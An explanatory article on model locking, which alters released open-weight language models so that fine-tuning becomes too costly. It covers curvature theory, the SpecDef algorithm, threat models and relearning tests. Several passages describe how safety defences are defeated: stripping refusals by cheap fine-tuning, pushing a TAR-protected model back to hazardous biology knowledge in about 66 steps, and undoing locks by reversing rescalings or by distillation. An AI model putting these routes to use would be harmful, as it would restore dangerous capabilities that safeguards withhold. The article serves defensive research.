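# Model locking: making released open-weight AI models impractical to fine-tune

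## What it means to lock a released model against training

Model locking means altering an AI model before publication so that anyone can still run it but further training costs too much to be worthwhile. It applies to open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. The lock obstructs fine-tuning, which is further training on new data to change what an already trained model does. A locked model gives nearly the same outputs as the original, and the difference appears only when somebody tries to train it.

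### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that keeps its model's weights private sells access through its own servers, so it can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, close accounts, and withdraw a version that turns out badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. But OpenAI could not recall users' copies of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published and which was being downloaded more than three million times a month.

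In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, a paper from Apple, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) list four benefits of open weights: people can move the model between hardware and software platforms, inspect and audit it, reuse it as a checkpoint, and fine-tune it. They present their lock as constraining only fine-tuning. This slightly understates its effect, since people usually reuse a checkpoint to train from it, but inspection and portability do survive. Casper and colleagues add that open release enabled independent safety research on DeepSeek R1, a model close to the frontier at the time.

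The loss of control is also clearest in fine-tuning. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the UK AI Security Institute warns that users can strip these safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. External filters shipped with the weights don't help, because users who run the model can switch them off.

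Developers also have a commercial motive for locking models. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an owner who releases a model under a licence that restricts commercial use, and a second party who fine-tunes it and sells the result through a paid service. The fine-tuning may erase traces in the outputs that would let an outsider recognise the original model. The licence gives the owner a legal claim, but the owner can pursue it only after discovering the violation. A lock would make the fine-tuning itself harder, which the licence does not do.

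### How training moves a model, and what slows it

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model's outputs fit the training examples. The standard procedure, gradient descent, computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight (the gradient) and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The new weights are the old weights minus *η* times the gradient, where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

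How large a step the procedure can afford depends on curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes along the way. Take a model with only two weights, *x* and *y*, whose loss is a bowl with its lowest point at zero:

loss = ½(100*x*² + *y*²)

The curvature is 100 in the *x* direction and 1 in the *y* direction, so the bowl is steep one way and shallow the other. The slopes are 100*x* and *y*, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* multiplies *x* by (1 − 100*η*) and *y* by (1 − *η*). With *η* = 1/100, one step removes the error in *x* but shrinks the error in *y* by only one percent. A larger *η* would reduce the error in *y* faster, but above 2/100 the multiplier for *x* falls below −1, and each step moves *x* across the bowl to a point higher up the other side. This is divergence, in which training makes the model worse without recovery because the steps are too large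 for the curvature.

The steep direction therefore limits progress in the shallow one. At a step of 1/100, cutting the error in *y* a thousandfold takes about 690 steps, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 690 times is roughly 1/1,000. If the 100 becomes 1,000,000 and nothing else changes, the bottom of the bowl stays where it was and *y* starts just as far from it, but the step must shrink to about 1/1,000,000, so the same reduction takes about 6.9 million steps. A lock that works through curvature is meant to slow the training of a real model in this way.

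For a model with billions of weights, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature in every direction. Its singular values summarise that curvature. Each is the factor by which the matrix stretches its input along one of its principal directions, and for the original bowl they are the two numbers 100 and 1. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, which is 100 for the original bowl and 1,000,000 for the altered one.

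Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* how the curvature of the loss limits the step size in training. If *L* is the bound on how fast the gradient can change, the best fixed step for gradient descent is 1/*L*. Steps between 1/*L* and 2/*L* oscillate, and steps above 2/*L* diverge. Since *L* is never smaller than the Hessian's largest singular value, raising that value enough forces the steps to be small. Their lock, spectral deformation (SpecDef), enlarges some of the singular values of the weight matrices to raise the curvature of the loss.

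The bowl example overstates the effect of curvature in some respects. Practical optimisers carry over part of the previous step as momentum, and with the best momentum method, the guaranteed number of steps on a convex loss grows only with the square root of *L*, so a 10,000-fold rise in curvature multiplies that number by 100. An optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight, would quickly minimise this particular bowl because its steep direction lies along a single weight. In a neural network, the steep directions generally cut across many weights, so scaling each weight's step separately is less effective, and how well a lock holds against Adam has to be tested by experiment.

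*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) raises a different objection, showing that a large condition number alone does not stop the loss from falling fast where the gradient is large. In the bowl example, the loss at *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 is 50.5. A single step with a step size of 1/100 removes the error in *x* and leaves a loss of about 0.49, so 99 percent of the loss is gone before the slow part begins. High curvature slows fine-tuning only if the desired change lies along the shallow directions.

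Fine-tuning also doesn't have to change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added beside them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might train one matrix of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, for a total of 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. This mainly saves memory. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that the training program must still work backwards through the layers of the full model to compute the gradient for the small matrices. LoRA therefore does not by itself get around a lock built into those layers. But because it needs less memory and anyone can use it, a lock that only stopped full fine-tuning would be of little use.

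### Where the idea came from

The idea of releasing a model that is hard to adapt to some uses goes back at least to *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022). The Stanford group reviewed existing controls, including export controls, user vetting and licences, and noted how little they achieve once weights are in circulation. Meta had restricted access to its Llama model, for example, but it leaked anyway. The group proposed "task blocking", which means training a model so that adapting it to a chosen harmful task is as hard as starting from scratch. The developer could aim to make the harmful task require more data, or to slow the convergence of training so that it requires more computing power. For computing power, the goal was to reduce to zero the amount saved by starting from the released model, rather than a randomly initialised one, to reach a given performance.

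Their experiment tested only the data side, and on a very small language model, BERT-tiny. They used professional biographies to try to stop the model from learning to identify a person's gender while keeping its ability to identify their profession. During training they repeatedly simulated an adversary's fine-tuning and adjusted the model so that the simulated attempts failed. They then gave a test adversary 50 trials to find good training settings. The blocked model did about as badly on gender as a randomly initialised one, and it kept its performance on professions. An older method, which removed the information without simulating fine-tuning, had no visible effect after the adversary's fine-tuning. The result is suggestive, but it covers only one pair of tasks, and the developers needed data for the harmful task in advance.

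*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), by Domenic Rosati of Dalhousie University and colleagues, applied the cost argument to language models by describing the attacker in terms of a budget of training steps. A model has "strong resistance" if no amount of training can push it past a set threshold of harmfulness, and "weak resistance" if doing so takes more steps than the budget allows. The paper also required a defence to leave the model as capable as before (stability) and to hold against harmful data that the defender has not seen (generalization). An optional condition, trainability, is that harmless fine-tuning should still work about as quickly as before. The paper included it because people with no bad intentions will press to have the defence undone if nobody can fine-tune the model.

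Several methods soon followed. *SOPHON* (2024) introduced "non-fine-tunable learning" for restricted tasks and reported that fine-tuning a protected model took about as much work as training from scratch, or more, across five optimisers and a range of learning rates. *Representation Noising* (2024) aimed to maximise the minimum number of training steps that a successful attack needs. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* presented TAR, a method meant to produce safeguards that survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But when Rosati and colleagues varied the learning rate for their 2026 paper, a TAR-protected model passed 60 percent on a test of hazardous biology knowledge after about 66 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁵. In late 2025, Casper estimated that current techniques withstand a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning, perhaps a couple of hundred at best.

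These methods aim to block particular harmful or restricted tasks, whereas model locking aims to block training on any task. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, presented by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues at a workshop on AI governance held with the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposed to "lock" training globally by making convergence too slow and unstable for any downstream task. The paper likened such locks to digital rights management. In the 2024 terminology, locking provides weak resistance against every dataset but gives up trainability. The developer does not have to decide what counts as harmful or collect examples of it, and an attacker gains nothing by choosing unusual data. However, locking also hinders everyone who wants to fine-tune the model for a harmless purpose.

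Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) independently pursue much the same goal in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, citing economic risks to the developer as well as safety risks. Their method depends on a secret that the developer keeps, but ordinary users of the released model do not need it.

In an older use of the word, from computer security and intellectual-property research, a locked model is often one that does not work properly without a key. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) build such a lock for image classifiers in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*. They add components that corrupt the model's internal signals and a detector that switches the corruption off when a small secret patch appears in a corner of the input image. Without the patch, a stolen model performs badly. *OML* (2024) goes further and proposes that every run of a distributed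 model should require the owner's permission, which the owner could sell. Unlike these schemes, which restrict use, model locking in Rosati's sense lets anyone use the model but restricts changes to it, so someone who only runs the model may never learn that it is locked.

### The formal definition

The 2025 workshop paper named the goal, and Sakamoto and colleagues turned it into a definition precise enough to test a method against. Call the ordinary model *f* and the published, altered model *g*. The alteration achieves model locking with tolerance *ε* and locking factor *κ*, where *κ* is greater than 1, if two things hold:

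- **Utility preservation.** On every downstream task, the loss of *g* is less than the loss of *f* plus *ε*.
- **Adaptation cost amplification.** For every task and every target level of performance *p*, the cost of bringing *g* to *p* is at least *κ* times the cost of bringing *f* to *p*.

Cost here means GPU-hours, the running time of the processors that do the training, because that is what the person fine-tuning the model pays for. It is the cost of the least expensive strategy that works, including time spent searching for a workable learning rate or batch size. If 10 GPU-hours are enough to teach an unlocked model a skill and the locking factor is 5, every method of teaching the locked model that skill must take at least 50 GPU-hours. The definition excludes the developer's expense in making the lock, since the developer pays it once and spreads it over every copy.

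GPU-hours can measure the effect of two quite different kinds of lock, because the total for fine-tuning is the number of steps multiplied by the GPU-hours per step. SpecDef increases the number of steps, as in the bowl example. DLR-Lock, proposed by Sakamoto and colleagues, increases the GPU-hours per step by replacing parts of the model with deep, thin networks that need few resources to run but many to train. It also disturbs convergence.

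This definition is demanding because it takes the minimum over every strategy a capable person might try. One strategy that succeeds with few resources is enough to prove that the locking factor is small, but a hundred failed strategies don't prove that it is large, because an untried one might succeed. Measured locking factors are therefore estimates based on the attacks people have thought of. Only a mathematical argument covering all strategies could guarantee a minimum.

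### Who is trying to train the model

"Everything a capable person might try" needs limits, because without them no lock would qualify. Sakamoto and colleagues assume that the modifier has all the published weights and knows exactly how the locking method works, lacking only any private information the developer used in applying it, such as a random choice. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883 that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. The assumption is realistic for open weights, since anyone can examine the file at leisure and the methods are in published papers.

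The only real restriction on the modifier is budget, which must be far below both the cost of pretraining a comparable model and the cost of distilling one. Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. It needs only the locked model's outputs, which a usable model has to provide. *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* notes that an attacker who cannot modify a model may distil it into one that he can. Sakamoto and colleagues treat the costs of pretraining and distillation as of the same order and concede that no lock withstands an attacker who can afford them. Rosati and colleagues exclude the same attackers in their 2026 paper.

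The exclusion caps the locking factor. Suppose that distilling an unlocked equivalent takes 100,000 GPU-hours and that a certain fine-tuning job on the original model takes 100. Someone with the locked model can always distil first and fine-tune afterwards, for a total of 100,100 GPU-hours, so the factor for that job cannot exceed about 1,000, however good the lock is. For a job that takes 10,000 GPU-hours, the cap is 11. A lock can therefore multiply the compute needed for small jobs far more than for large ones. Small jobs also matter most for safeguards, because removing safeguards takes few training steps.

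Rosati and colleagues distinguish two settings, according to what people want and how hard they will try. In the safety setting there is no adversary. A developer wants to show that it took reasonable care, or to prevent accidental or casual misuse, such as a firm fine-tuning a model on harmless customer records and weakening its refusals without noticing. In the security setting a motivated attacker, whose skill and funding may vary, tries to defeat the lock. Rosati and colleagues consider their own lock useful for safety. For security, they say that an attacker with sufficient knowledge can restore fast training, though the model becomes larger. They add that even a lock that made training require a substantial budget would deter only the unskilled and the poorly funded, not a state developing weapons.

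The two settings call for different measurements of the same lock. Sakamoto and colleagues' definition, which takes the minimum over all strategies, suits the security setting. The safety setting calls for measuring how the lock affects someone who follows a standard recipe and isn't looking for a way around it. The two measurements can differ enormously. Certain simple rescalings of neighbouring layers slow a model's training badly without changing its outputs, but someone who knows the trick can reverse them with negligible effort. Such a lock has a factor of about 1 under the formal definition, although it might well frustrate an unsuspecting user.

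It is doubtful how far the safety setting can be treated on its own, because people can share unlocked copies. Sakamoto and colleagues observe that one party may recover an unlocked model and distribute it to others, so the lock has to be broken only once. The thousands of models on Hugging Face without safeguards already circulate in this way. Someone who would never have defeated the lock can then download an unlocked copy, so the lock protects against casual misuse only as well as it protects against the most capable person willing to share.

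## How stretching the weights slows training

The case for SpecDef links the weights to the curvature of the loss, and the curvature to the number of training steps. Rosati and colleagues prove the first link themselves and take the second from classical optimisation theory. The second is easier to follow and explains why they chose curvature.

### How many steps are enough

Let *L* again be the bound on how fast the gradient can change, known as the smoothness constant. Let *D* be the distance from the starting weights to a solution, and *δ* the accuracy the trainer wants. Plain gradient descent with steps of 1/*L* is sure to reach a point where the gradient is no longer than *δ* within

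(*LD*/*δ*)² steps.

In the proof, each step of size 1/*L* lowers the loss by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2*L*. The loss can fall by at most *G*, the gap between its starting value and its minimum, so the squared gradient lengths over *t* steps add up to at most 2*LG*. Their average is therefore at most 2*LG*/*t*, so the smallest is at most *δ*² after 2*LG*/*δ*² steps. Smoothness also limits *G* to ½*LD*², and substituting this gives the formula.

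The last substitution makes the count grow with the square of *L*, which makes a lock look more effective than it is. A lock that preserves the model's outputs doesn't change the starting loss, and when the count is written in terms of *G*, it grows only in proportion to *L*.

If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), Nesterov's accelerated method does much better. It adds momentum and computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current position. It is sure to bring the loss within *δ* of its minimum after

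√(2*LD*²/*δ*) − 1 steps.

With *D* = 1 and *δ* = 0.01, the formula gives about 140 steps for *L* = 100 and about 14,000 for *L* = 1,000,000. No method that uses only gradients can guarantee a better rate for all such losses. Rosati and colleagues use this formula so that their argument covers the most favourable case for the person training. They leave out Adam and other common optimisers, whose guarantees are weaker and also depend on *L*.

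### Why they chose curvature

The trainer chooses *δ*, so the developer can influence these formulas only through *D* and *L*. A third option, which the formulas don't cover, is to release the model at a bad local minimum, a dip where the loss is still high but gradient descent cannot climb out. Rosati and colleagues reject this option because theory suggests that such minima are rare in deep networks and may not always exist. Finding one is also computationally intractable, and training methods that add random noise can escape it.

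Increasing *D* would mean moving the released weights far from any solution to the harmful task. But pretraining has already put the weights close to good solutions for many tasks, which is why fine-tuning takes so few steps. Methods that push the weights away by training them to raise the loss on harmful data have not worked well.

That leaves *L*, which has no obvious upper limit. The developer can raise it until the only stable steps are too small for training to make useful progress. Rosati and colleagues also considered making the gradients noisy, but researchers had already defeated that method in work on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a classifier). Flattening the loss everywhere seemed no better, since a flatter loss permits larger steps.

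Earlier defences had not stretched the weights this way. The group measured the weight matrices of models protected by Representation Noising, TAR and several other methods, and found that the singular values looked almost the same as in the unprotected Llama model, with none above about 15.

### From one matrix to the curvature of the loss

The Hessian of a model with eight billion weights has about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many for a developer to compute and adjust. Rosati and colleagues therefore look for a lower bound on its largest singular value that depends on something the developer can change directly.

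The Hessian divides into blocks, one for each pair of weight matrices. Each block describes how the slope of the loss with respect to one matrix changes as the other matrix changes. The Hessian's largest singular value is at least as large as that of any block, so one block with high curvature is enough to give the whole Hessian high curvature.

In a three-layer network, the input *x* passes through a matrix *W*₁, an activation function (a simple nonlinear operation on each number), a second matrix *W*₂, another activation, and a vector of weights *w*₃ that produces the output. If each layer has a single weight and the activations leave their inputs unchanged, the output is *w*₃*w*₂*w*₁*x*. Its slope with respect to *w*₁ is *w*₃*w*₂*x*, which changes at the rate *w*₂*x* as *w*₃ changes. This rate is the curvature between *w*₁ and *w*₃, so making *w*₂ 1,000 times larger makes that curvature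 1,000 times larger.

With full matrices, the block for the first and third layers has the form *A* × *W*₂ᵀ × *C*, where *W*₂ᵀ is *W*₂ with its rows and columns exchanged. *A* contains the input and the slopes of the first activation, and *C* contains the slopes of the second. The developer controls neither *A* nor *C*, which depend on the data, but does control *W*₂. The theorem gives

largest singular value of the Hessian ≥ *s*(*A*) × *s*(*W*₂) × *s*(*C*) × cos *θ*₁ × cos *θ*₂

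where *s*(*W*₂) is the largest singular value of *W*₂, and *s*(*A*) and *s*(*C*) are singular values of the other two factors. The two cosines measure alignment, meaning how far the directions that one matrix stretches coincide with the directions that the next one passes on.

Alignment matters because the next matrix can discard the part of a signal that *W* stretches. Suppose *W* stretches the horizontal direction by 1,000 and leaves the vertical direction alone, and the next matrix keeps only the part of a signal along one line. If that line is horizontal, the product stretches by 1,000. If it is at 60 degrees to the horizontal, the product stretches by about 500, since the cosine of 60 degrees is one half. If it is vertical, the next matrix discards the enlarged part and the product stretches by only 1. The theorem's lower bound is then zero, so it guarantees nothing. A developer can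 make it more likely that some of the stretch survives by stretching several directions of the matrix or several matrices.

Rosati and colleagues checked the bound on networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, with layers four units wide and 30 random starting points. When they raised the largest singular value of the middle matrix from 1 to 1,000, the largest singular value of the Hessian rose on average from about 1.5 to 580. At 1,000, the bound averaged about 310. In a small attention network (attention is how a language model combines information from different words), the Hessian's largest singular value rose from 2.5 to 1,400, while the bound was about 260. The bound held in both cases but was well below the true value, and curvature grew roughly in proportion to the stretch.

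They then trained three other small networks on random data while raising the singular values from 1 to 50, and found that the number of training steps rose with the curvature. But they set each run's learning rate to 0.1 divided by the measured curvature, so networks with higher curvature automatically took smaller steps. The experiment therefore shows that training takes longer with smaller steps, but not whether a trainer who searched for the best learning rate would have needed such small ones.

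The method needs a network with more than one layer of weights. In ordinary linear regression, which fits a single layer by least squares, the Hessian depends only on the input data, so a developer cannot change it by stretching the weights.

The proof also assumes that the model is still far from solving the new task. Training depends on the curvature of the loss, which is the sum of two terms, and the proof controls only the first by bounding the second derivatives of the network's output. This term contains those second derivatives multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the output, so it fades as the model's errors shrink. The other, the Gauss–Newton term, comes from the squared slopes of the output with respect to the weights. Rosati and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for fine-tuning but acknowledge that the Gauss–Newton term can dominate near the end of training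 and partly offset the effect they rely on.

### The SpecDef algorithm

Stretching a matrix on its own would wreck the model, because every later layer would receive distorted signals. SpecDef therefore pairs each stretch with a correction. The developer runs it once, before release:

1. Choose the layers to alter.
2. Decompose each chosen weight matrix *W* into *U* Σ *V*ᵀ. Here *V*ᵀ and *U* only rotate or reflect, and Σ holds the singular values, so any matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation.
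3. Multiply the *k* largest singular values by a number *α* and reassemble the matrix, which gives *W*′ = *U* Σ′ *V*ᵀ.
4. Insert a new layer directly after *W*′, with the matrix *U* Σ Σ′⁻¹ *U*ᵀ, which shrinks the same *k* directions by the factor *α*.

The outputs stay the same because the inserted layer exactly undoes the stretch. When the two matrices multiply, *U*ᵀ cancels *U* and Σ′⁻¹ cancels Σ′, leaving *U* Σ *V*ᵀ, which is *W*. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first number of a signal by 3 and the second by 0.5 turns (2, 4) into (6, 2). With *α* = 1,000 and *k* = 1, the altered matrix multiplies the first number by 3,000 instead, turning (2, 4) into (6,000, 2). The inserted layer then divides the first number by 1,000, which restores (6, 2). In a real model, rounding leaves a tiny discrepancy, so the formal definition allows a small tolerance.

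The inserted layer has no activation function between it and the altered matrix, so its correction cancels the stretch in any architecture, though it makes the model larger. A developer could avoid the extra layer by building the correction into the original model's next matrix, but an activation function usually separates the two matrices, and a correction applied after it would no longer cancel the stretch. The method takes little computation, and altering ten layers of OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model took under 15 seconds.

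For language models, Rosati and colleagues usually stretched the 25 largest singular values of each of five matrices, chosen at random from the value and output matrices of the attention layers and the gate matrices of the layers that follow. They avoided the query and key matrices because these often flatten some directions to zero, which makes the alignment factors in the bound unfavourable. Depth mattered less than the type of matrix. Altering a single value or output matrix made the model resist harmful fine-tuning at every depth they tried, whereas altering one other type worked near the start of the model but largely failed further on. Raising *k* made training diverge sooner at moderate learning rates but made little difference at the smallest rate.

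The choice of *α* depends on the smallest learning rate that still has an effect. Computers store weights with limited precision, so a change smaller than the gap between neighbouring storable numbers is lost to rounding. If a weight is stored to three digits as 1.00, adding 0.000001 leaves it at 1.00. Even a change that survives rounding may be too small to matter in a practical number of training steps. Rosati and colleagues observe that many language models fail to learn at rates below 10⁻⁶. They suggest starting with *α* at one million, the reciprocal of that rate. If the curvature is then at least a million, training diverges at any learning rate above about two millionths, and the rates that remain stable are close to those too small to have an effect.

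This minimum rate varies from model to model and has to be measured. It was 10⁻⁷ for a 360-million-parameter model in the same paper, and 10⁻⁵ for a model from Deep Ignorance, a project that filters dangerous material out of training data. It also depends on how long training runs. For Llama, lower rates never reached the target within 510 steps, but they might within 50,000. The developer therefore has to test each model and adjust *α*, the number of layers and *k* until training fails at all the rates that worked before. In several cases an *α* far below the reciprocal was enough.

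The 2025 workshop version used the same relation between the weights' singular values and curvature, but Rosati and colleagues presented it as a way to control the conditioning of the Hessian. They described an efficient iterative algorithm and gave only early empirical results. The 2026 paper replaces the iteration with the single pass described above and bases the argument on the largest singular value alone instead of the ratio of largest to smallest.

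### A model with three weights

A very small model shows both how the lock slows training and where it fails to. Let the output be

*abx*₁ + *cx*₂

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are inputs and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights. Only the product *ab* affects the output, so *a* and *b* play the part of two consecutive layers, and *c* stands for the rest of the network. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, half the mean squared error is

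loss = ½(*ab* − *p*)² + ½(*c* − *q*)²

plus a constant, where *p* and *q* are the values that the new task requires.

If training starts with *a* = *b* = 1 and *p* = 1, the product is already right and only *c* has to change. The largest curvature in the *a* and *b* directions is *a*² + *b*² = 2, and the curvature in the *c* direction is 1. The step size is therefore 1/2. Each step halves the error in *c*, and ten steps reduce it 1,024-fold.

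Now set *a* = 1,000 and *b* = 1/1,000. The product is still 1 and every output is the same, but *a*² + *b*² is now slightly more than 1,000,000. Any small error in the product would grow with a step above two millionths, so the step has to shrink to about one millionth. *c* is unchanged and its curvature is still 1, but each step now removes only a millionth of its error. Reducing that error a thousandfold takes about 6.9 million steps.

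The alteration need not slow a change to the product itself. Suppose the new task requires *p* = 1.1. In the original model, one step of size 1/2 moves *a* and *b* to 1.05 each, for a product of 1.1025. In the altered model, one step of size one millionth hardly changes *a*, but the slope with respect to *b* is −100, so *b* moves from 0.001 to 0.0011. The product is then almost exactly 1.1, which is closer to the target than the original model's product after one step.

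The step-count formula gives the same answer when applied to each change separately. For Nesterov's method, the count depends on *LD*², where *D* is the distance the weights must travel. For the product, *L* rises from 2 to a million, but *D* shrinks, so *LD*² is about 0.01 before and after. For *c*, *D* stays the same, so *LD*² rises 500,000-fold along with *L*. The lock therefore slows only changes outside the stretched directions. In a large model, these should be most of the changes fine-tuning might need, since SpecDef usually stretches 25 directions in each of five matrices. But if a task mainly needs changes along the stretched directions, this argument gives no reason to expect a delay.

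The example is also relevant to the gap in the proof. The output's second derivative with respect to *a* and *b* is *x*₁, whatever the weights are, so the alteration doesn't change it. The whole rise in curvature comes from the Gauss–Newton term, which contains the square of the output's slope with respect to *b*. That slope, *ax*₁, is now 1,000 times larger, so its square is a million times larger. This term does not fade as the errors shrink, so the lock on *c* lasts to the end of training. The same can happen under SpecDef, because the stretched matrix multiplies the signals entering the inserted layer by *α*. Curvature can then grow with the square of *α*, which may help explain why values of *α* far below the reciprocal of the learning rate were enough.

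### Why a worse guarantee does not prove slow training

Both step-count formulas give a number of steps that is certainly enough, not the number that is necessary. A rise in *L* increases this number, but actual training may still finish long before reaching it. Rosati and colleagues write the results with a "≥" sign and call them lower bounds on the number of steps, which can be read as meaning that training needs at least that many. The fact that no gradient method can improve on Nesterov's rate means only that some convex loss is that slow to minimise, and the loss of a particular model on a particular task may be much easier.

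The limit on step size is a better basis for the argument, because it implies a minimum number of steps once the size of the gradient is known. If step sizes above 2/*L* make training diverge and the gradient is never longer than *g*, no step of plain gradient descent can move the weights further than 2*g*/*L*. Moving a distance *d* therefore takes at least *dL*/(2*g*) steps. With an initial error of 1 in *c*, the distance is about 1, the slope is at most 1 and *L* is a million, so the minimum is about 500,000 steps. For *b*, the distance is 0.0001 and the slope is 100, so the minimum is half a step and a single step may be enough. High curvature slows a change only if the gradient driving it is small relative to the curvature.

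*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, by Quoc Nguyen of Monash University and colleagues, develops this objection in terms of condition numbers. It examines a standard result for losses that curve upwards in every direction: if the step size is one over the largest curvature, each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the condition number. Earlier work on immunization had concluded that a large *R* makes training slow. Nguyen and colleagues reply that a large *R* is necessary for slow training but not sufficient. The result guarantees fast training when *R* is small, but it guarantees very little when *R* is large, so training may still be fast.

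In the three-weight model, raising *a* while lowering *b* in proportion leaves the output unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the condition number is infinite even before anyone alters the model. The original model still needs only ten training steps.

To say when training really is slow, Nguyen and colleagues bound the remaining loss from both sides. Write *σ* for the largest curvature and "gap" for the difference between the current loss and its minimum. With a step of 1/*σ*, the upper bound is

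gap after *t* steps ≤ (1 − 1/*R*)ᵗ × starting gap

and other step sizes add a term that grows with the squared gradients. The lower bound is new. For *R* above 2 and learning rates *η* between 1/(*Rσ*) and 2/*σ*, it is

gap after *t* steps ≥ (1 − 1/*R*)³ᵗ × starting gap − (*η* − 1/(*Rσ*)) × (1 − 1/*R*²) × *S*

where *S* is a weighted sum of the squared lengths of the gradients along the way. A second formula of the same kind covers smaller learning rates. A large *R* keeps the first term close to the starting gap, but large gradients make *S* large, and the bound then drops below zero and rules nothing out. A developer who wants to be sure of slow training needs both a high condition number and small gradients on the harmful task.

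The bowl from the previous section, ½(100*x*² + *y*²), has *R* = 100 and *σ* = 100. At *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where only movement in the shallow direction can reduce the loss, the loss is 0.5. After one step of size 1/100, the bounds on the loss are 0.475 and 0.495, and the actual value is 0.490. Starting from *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 instead, the squared gradient is about 10,000 and the bounds are roughly −50 and 50, so they allow the actual drop from 50.5 to 0.49. Even in the first, more favourable case, the lower bound reaches zero after about 40 steps, when the true loss has fallen by a little over half. The number of steps this takes grows in proportion to *R*, so with a condition number of a million the lower bound would stay above zero for about 400,000 steps.

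A plateau, where the loss is high but the gradient is small, can exist only if the curvature in some direction is very small. Nguyen and colleagues show that the loss can exceed its minimum by at most the squared length of the gradient divided by twice the smallest curvature. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the smallest curvature is 1, the loss is within 0.005 of its minimum, so the model has practically learned the task already. If the smallest curvature is 0.0001, the loss can be as much as 50 above its minimum.

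These bounds also rest on assumptions that do not hold for large models. They require positive curvature in every direction, which even the three-weight model lacks. They also cover only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, not the small random batches used in practice. For language models, the bounds indicate which quantities matter but cannot certify how many steps training would take.

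By this standard, SpecDef changes one of the two quantities in the wrong direction, because the stretch that raises the curvature also enlarges some of the gradients. The slope for *b*, for example, became 1,000 times larger. Rosati and colleagues report that a small *α* can speed up training with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. They intend the method for values of *α* so high that training diverges at every learning rate that has an effect. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens in a real model, because it can't be determined from the step-count formulas or the bound on the Hessian.

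Some experimental evidence suggests that small gradients can matter more than a high condition number. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems with 20 percent harmful examples mixed in, then measured the share of its answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model flagged as harmful. Without their defence, the share was 23.9 percent. Preparing the model with a term that raises the condition number reduced it to 20.1 percent, while a term that flattens the harmful loss around the released weights reduced it to 10.4 percent. Using both terms, as their method BECON does, reduced it to 3.7 percent.

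Rosati and colleagues found a similar pattern in older defences. In runs where Representation Noising and two unlearning methods resisted fine-tuning, training entered a region where gradients were small and the loss barely changed. They suggest that the harmful data mainly activated directions in which the weight matrices have small singular values. The trainer could not compensate with a larger learning rate, because other directions were still steep enough to cause divergence. But modest changes to the curvature restored fast training.

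The BECON comparison is limited evidence about SpecDef. BECON raises the condition number through ordinary training, using a rough estimate of the curvature on harmful examples, and it has to keep the model trainable for other purposes. SpecDef multiplies singular values by 10,000 or more and is not designed to preserve trainability. A small increase in the condition number may have little effect even if a very large one stops training.

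## Tests of the stretched-weight lock, and the proof of its limit

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on three language models, an image generator and a toy classifier to find out whether training diverges at every learning rate that has an effect. They also proved a limit on how hard this kind of lock can be to undo.

### Two tests on Llama

The main test is relearning, or fine-tuning that restores knowledge a developer had tried to remove. The group took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that an existing method, ELM, had stripped of hazardous biology knowledge. This version scored 20 percent on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, which is no better than guessing. They trained it on 1,020 of the questions for up to 510 steps and tested it on 255 others. The attack counted as a success if accuracy passed 60 percent, above the roughly 50 percent that ordinary Llama models score.

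In the other test, harmful fine-tuning, the group trained Llama on 6,000 harmful questions with harmful answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset. A classifier then judged the model's answers to 64 new questions. The attack counted as a success if the classifier marked more than 60 percent of the answers as harmful.

In both tests, they locked five randomly chosen matrices and trained all the weights with AdamW, a variant of Adam. They did three runs at each of five learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. Every ten steps, they checked the score and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary writing. A run ended when the model reached the target or its perplexity doubled, which they counted as divergence.

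They count divergence as a success for the lock, following Henderson and colleagues' argument that a broken model is of no use to an attacker. A run can therefore end after few steps either because the attack worked or because the model broke. The table gives the average number of steps before a run ended, and whether the runs ended because the model broke.

| Test and learning rate | Unlocked | *α* = 1,000 | *α* = 10,000 | *α* = 1,000,000 |
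|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning, 10⁻⁶ | 120, target reached | 176, some broke | 13, all broke | 10, all broke |
| Relearning, 10⁻⁵ | 26, target reached | 16, all broke | 10, all broke | 10, all broke |
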